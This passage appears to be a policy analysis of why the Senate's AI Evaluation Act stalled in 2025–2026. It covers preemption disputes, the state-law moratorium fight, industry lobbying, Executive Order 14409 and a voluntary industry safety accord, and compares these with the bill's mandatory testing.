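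Republican support depended on preemption. A national AI bill also needed at least seven Senate Democrats that year, according to *Cantwell signals openness to AI framework*, a newsletter on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, and many Democrats did not want to give up state laws for a weaker federal one. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Thune and Schumer. They asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed and for mandatory independent audits before models were deployed, whether internally or externally (ARI published the letter).

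Disagreement had become public a week earlier, when Cantwell, the ranking Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns on X about the talks. She was not in the negotiating group, but a committee deal that excluded her would have struggled to attract other Democrats. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, attributed the trouble to differences over how far the bill should go, but still called it the most likely route to action that year. At one point, disagreements with Anthropic also put an agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026).

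Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election had almost gone by September 16. On September 29 the talks were at a standstill. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said the two sides had not agreed on a bill and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck". A deadline and the majority leader's support had not been enough to settle the terms.

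The failure of these talks makes Cruz's indifference a weaker explanation for the Evaluation Act's fate. His indifference kept the bill from a markup, but his committee did not produce its preferred alternative either. A more sympathetic chair could have arranged a vote on the bill, but its sponsors would then have faced the same disputes on the Senate floor over federal power and state laws.

### What changes in January 2027

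In early December 2026 the Evaluation Act was still in the Commerce Committee, with no vote scheduled. It will lapse on January 3. Blackburn's package will have no formal standing in the new Congress either. Cosponsors do not carry over, so Hawley and Blumenthal will have to recruit them again.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Cruz will lose the Commerce chair, which removes the most immediate obstacle to a markup. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and former chair, is most likely to succeed him, but she might not take up this bill.

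In October, Cantwell released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and in 2024 she had tried to make the Commerce Department's testing institute permanent. Her committee oversees that department's technology work and would have to share influence over an Energy Department program with another committee. She therefore has both policy and jurisdictional reasons to prefer a Commerce regulator. The sponsors could improve their chances by moving the program to Commerce, or by offering the weapons laboratories' classified testing as one part of her bill.

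Hawley will also lose both of his subcommittee chairs, and with them the power to call hearings like the one in September. Blumenthal is in line to lead the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, where he is now the ranking member, and could use it to demand documents from AI companies. Hawley was the lead sponsor in 2025, but it would make sense for Blumenthal to lead a reintroduced bill, because a majority-party senator has more influence over what a committee takes up.

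Committees are already competing to lead on AI. The New York Times reported in November that turf battles were slowing bipartisan efforts, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a Senate select committee on AI that could subpoena company executives and their communications. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who sits on Commerce, wrote to the candidates for majority leader on November 19, asking them to take up AI safety from their first day.

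The Evaluation Act will also look more modest than it did in 2025, because it now competes with the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER proposals. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". A Democratic majority may see little reason to start with a program that only tests and reports. But the majority will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Trump's opposition to regulation makes his signature doubtful. The Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blackburn have already supported, could become the fallback if the stronger bills fail to win those votes.

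## Opposition from the White House, the Republican Party and industry

The Evaluation Act would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law over a veto by President Trump. By the time Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, Trump had spent eight months undoing the Biden administration's rules for AI developers.

### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, about seven weeks after the senators released their framework. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model weights and the results of its safety tests. It did not need a license, and it could release the model without government approval.

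The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also recommended a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations, to keep them from relying on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", Roll Call reported. But the plan called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating the national security risks of frontier models, as CSIS noted. The Evaluation Act, introduced two months later, shared that aim and differed mainly in requiring companies to take part.

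The administration also focused on a narrower set of dangers than the Evaluation Act did. In June 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The announcement did not mention loss of control, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Evaluation Act lists loss of control first among the incidents to test for.

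### Would testing hand the lead to China?

Republican leaders' main argument against new rules is that the United States is racing China and must not slow down. Cruz made this argument at a hearing in September 2025, and Joni Ernst and Rick Scott repeated it at Hawley's hearing a year later.

The argument depends on the American lead being short. If American companies are six months ahead and a government test takes three, each new model would lose half its time as the best product available. The delay could be longer under the Evaluation Act, which sets no deadline for the department to finish. Chinese companies selling in Europe, Asia or Africa would not have to wait. Customers there might build their businesses around a Chinese model and keep using it after the American one arrived. If China produced the most dangerous systems first, an American testing program would not cover them.

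Hawley and Blumenthal do not deny the rivalry. Their 2023 framework called for export controls on chips and models, and the Evaluation Act would test whether a foreign adversary could turn an American system into a weapon. Hawley mostly answers that winning the race does not justify giving up Americans' rights. "Just because we're in a new technological age doesn't mean the Constitution is outdated," he told Roll Call in 2025. He also said existing rules let AI corporations "do whatever they want".

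That reply is about who benefits from AI and doesn't address delay. A better answer is that the Evaluation Act would hold up a model's release, but the company could keep using the model internally and start training the next one. The company would lose sales during the wait, but its research would continue. Since 2023, China has also required security assessments of many chatbots before their public release, though mainly to control political content.

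The argument that the United States would lose its edge over China is strong against a review with no time limit but much weaker against a short one. It is also used against proposals that neither senator has made. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, warned that the country would lose its edge if it imposed "a moratorium on the development of AI". The Evaluation Act contains no moratorium, and Blumenthal had rejected a pause in 2023 for much the same reason.

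### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies from following 50 sets of rules. Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws.

The moratorium was put in a budget bill because senators cannot filibuster certain budget bills. However, the Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget from those bills. Cruz's committee tried to satisfy the rule by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that a state wanting the money would have to suspend its AI laws. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Transformer, called the new funding a "fig leaf", but the moratorium survived the Senate's procedural review.

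Hawley said the provision "better be out" and was prepared to offer an amendment to remove it. Blackburn also objected. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a revised moratorium would still endanger the act. Outside the Senate, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the provision. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

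On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for child safety and performers' rights. Safety groups, artists and others said the exceptions were too vague to protect much. One group warned that companies could use the wording to challenge "nearly any state law in court", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and offered an amendment to strip the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

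Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Evaluation Act three months after the vote. The bill did not attract a comparable majority, although the vote had looked like a mandate for regulating AI.

The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium agreed only on opposing it. Some wanted to protect children or musicians, some to defend states' rights, and some thought AI was dangerous. A senator who believes that Missouri or Tennessee should write its own rules may dislike a federal testing program as much as a federal moratorium. Senators could remove the moratorium without settling these differences because doing so left every existing law in place. A new program requires agreement on which models it covers, which department runs it and what happens to a company that refuses to take part.

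The tally also overstates opposition to the moratorium. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was clearly going to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it, though he kept looking for another way to pass one.

Senate procedure also made the Evaluation Act harder to pass. Senators can force votes on amendments to a budget bill, and a simple majority decides most of them. The Act's sponsors could not force a vote this way, and the bill would have needed 60 votes.

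Touchberry (2026) wrote in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that by September 2026 lawmakers were "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. The White House had meanwhile resumed the fight over state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them.

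### What the industry spent

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly. *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), counted 3,570 registered federal lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, 26 percent of the total. Most of them worked for corporate interests (Moore 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). The count includes anyone who listed AI among their subjects, so many of these lobbyists probably never discussed frontier models.

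Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, lobbying on AI brought in more than $53 million, up 36 percent from a year earlier, and over 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the biggest spenders.

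Investors and executives also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal was on the ballot in 2026, but the money gave their colleagues a reason to consider the political risk of joining them.

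How much of the lobbying concerned the two senators' proposals is impossible to calculate. Lobbyists report a quarterly total and a list of subjects, and they do not have to divide the money among bills. The lists themselves show little:

- One lobbying record on ProPublica names the 2023 framework. The same client lobbied on "catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a safety group than a developer.
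- OpenAI's record from the 118th Congress, in ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, includes Thune's bill on self-certification and the election bill that Hawley wrote with Klobuchar. It includes nothing by Hawley and Blumenthal together.
- In early 2026 Anthropic reported lobbying on military procurement and export controls, and OpenAI on copyright and cybersecurity. Meta and Google both listed bills on children's online safety, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That description might include the GUARD Act.

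The clearest industry opposition to one of their bills concerned liability. In December 2023 the trade group NetChoice, whose members include Amazon and Google, used its piece *Congress* to attack the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act as a rush to "do something". It complained that the bill had never had a hearing and that the sponsors had not examined their own definitions.

### What the companies said

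OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing in 2023. OpenAI had changed its position by May 2025, when Altman testified before Cruz's committee. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". A license to release a model is a form of prior approval, although Altman might say that he objected only to heavy-handed rules and still favored some others.

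The political change in Washington probably contributed to companies' declining support for licensing. In 2023 a licensing law looked likely, and a company that offered to accept a license could hope to influence the details. By 2025 the president opposed such laws, and a company gained nothing by asking for one.

No leading developer appears to have taken a public position on the Evaluation Act. The bill's best-known critics were writers and policy analysts, such as those at Reason. The companies may have seen no need to attack a bill that was not advancing.

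In 2026 the largest developers again said they wanted a federal law. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks among Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. Anthropic circulated its own bill. When Altman declined to testify at Hawley's September hearing, an OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. The spokesperson promised to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse his bill.

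The rest of the industry was less welcoming. NetChoice objected to compulsory audits in the House's main frontier AI bill, saying they could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. So the companies were more open to regulation in 2026 than in 2025, but they had not returned to Altman's 2023 proposal.

### Government review without a law

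The White House took testing more seriously because of Anthropic's Mythos model. After Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have been stricter than the Evaluation Act, which does not require a model to pass any test.

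Trump rejected an order hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft "nearly identical" to the final order. Both could be right if officials had removed the mandatory tests before May 21.

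Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on June 2. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a review in three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
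3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on June 26, after talks with the administration.

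The government cited a national security concern that it did not disclose at the time. Five Democratic senators, not including Blumenthal, described the episode in an August letter, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They accepted that the officials might have had good reasons, but asked what standards the administration used, which laws it relied on and how a company could appeal. They also used the China argument against the administration, writing that foreign customers have a reason to choose a Chinese model if Washington can switch off an American one without warning. They noted that one Chinese AI lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June 12 order.

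Bullock (2026), who works on AI law, called the June order "a de facto licensing regime" in *Congress Should Do Something*. He objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and given the company no due process, but he did not claim to know whether the decision was wise.

### "Self-policing"

Trump returned to opposing regulation in September 2026, after current and former employees of AI companies warned publicly that the technology could endanger humanity. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to Solender, he also claimed that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

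Johnson said the next day that the companies could "self-police" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down, Roll Call reported. Tillis, another Republican, rejected the president's use of the word "hoax", but he too wanted companies to write the first rules and Congress to put some of them into law later.

On September 29 Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised to keep strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the text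 acknowledged it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amodei said at the event that the technology carried "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Hawley held his hearing on rogue agents the following day.

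The accord and the June order overlap with the Evaluation Act, but each leaves the company free to stay out:

| | Who examines the model or the company | Can a developer decline? | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Yes | The government, which may share them with developers and researchers |
| September 2026 accord | The company's own staff and an auditor | Yes | A committee of the company's board |
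| Evaluation Act | Energy Department testers and, where feasible, outside experts | No; at least $1 million per day | The developer and Congress |

### Does executive review make the bill unnecessary?

A senator could reasonably object that a second testing program at the Energy Department might only duplicate existing work. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers before release, and the June order gives the NSA a role in classified testing. The administration added three of those agreements and issued the order within months of the Mythos announcement, while the Evaluation Act remained in committee.

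Hawley answered in September that the existing reviews were good but informal. He told Roll Call he wanted "a little more process around it" so that the country would know the reviews would continue. The history of Biden's order supports him, since Trump ended it with a signature after less than 15 months. Trump or a future president could end the current reviews as easily. A company can also refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

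The order's definition depends on a model's skill at cyberattacks, so a model that deceived its operators or helped someone make a pathogen, but was only average at hacking, would fall outside it. The Evaluation Act would cover that model if its developer had used enough computing power to train it. Under the Act, Congress would also receive a plan based on the test results, while the order requires no report to Congress.

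The reviews also weaken the argument about competition with China. An administration determined to beat China decided that the government could hold a model for 30 days without losing the race, at least when the developer agreed. A compulsory review of the same length therefore seems unlikely to be ruinous.

Executive review thus strengthens the case for a statute, but less so the case for the Evaluation Act as written. The five senators wanted published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal, none of which the Act provides. It also would not limit the export control powers that Commerce used in June, so the government could still shut down a model that had been through every Energy Department test. Bullock preferred to start from the House draft, the Great American AI Act, which would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules for audits and disclosure, but he opposed its broad override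 of state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal could meet much of the criticism by adding a 30-day limit and a right of appeal to their bill.
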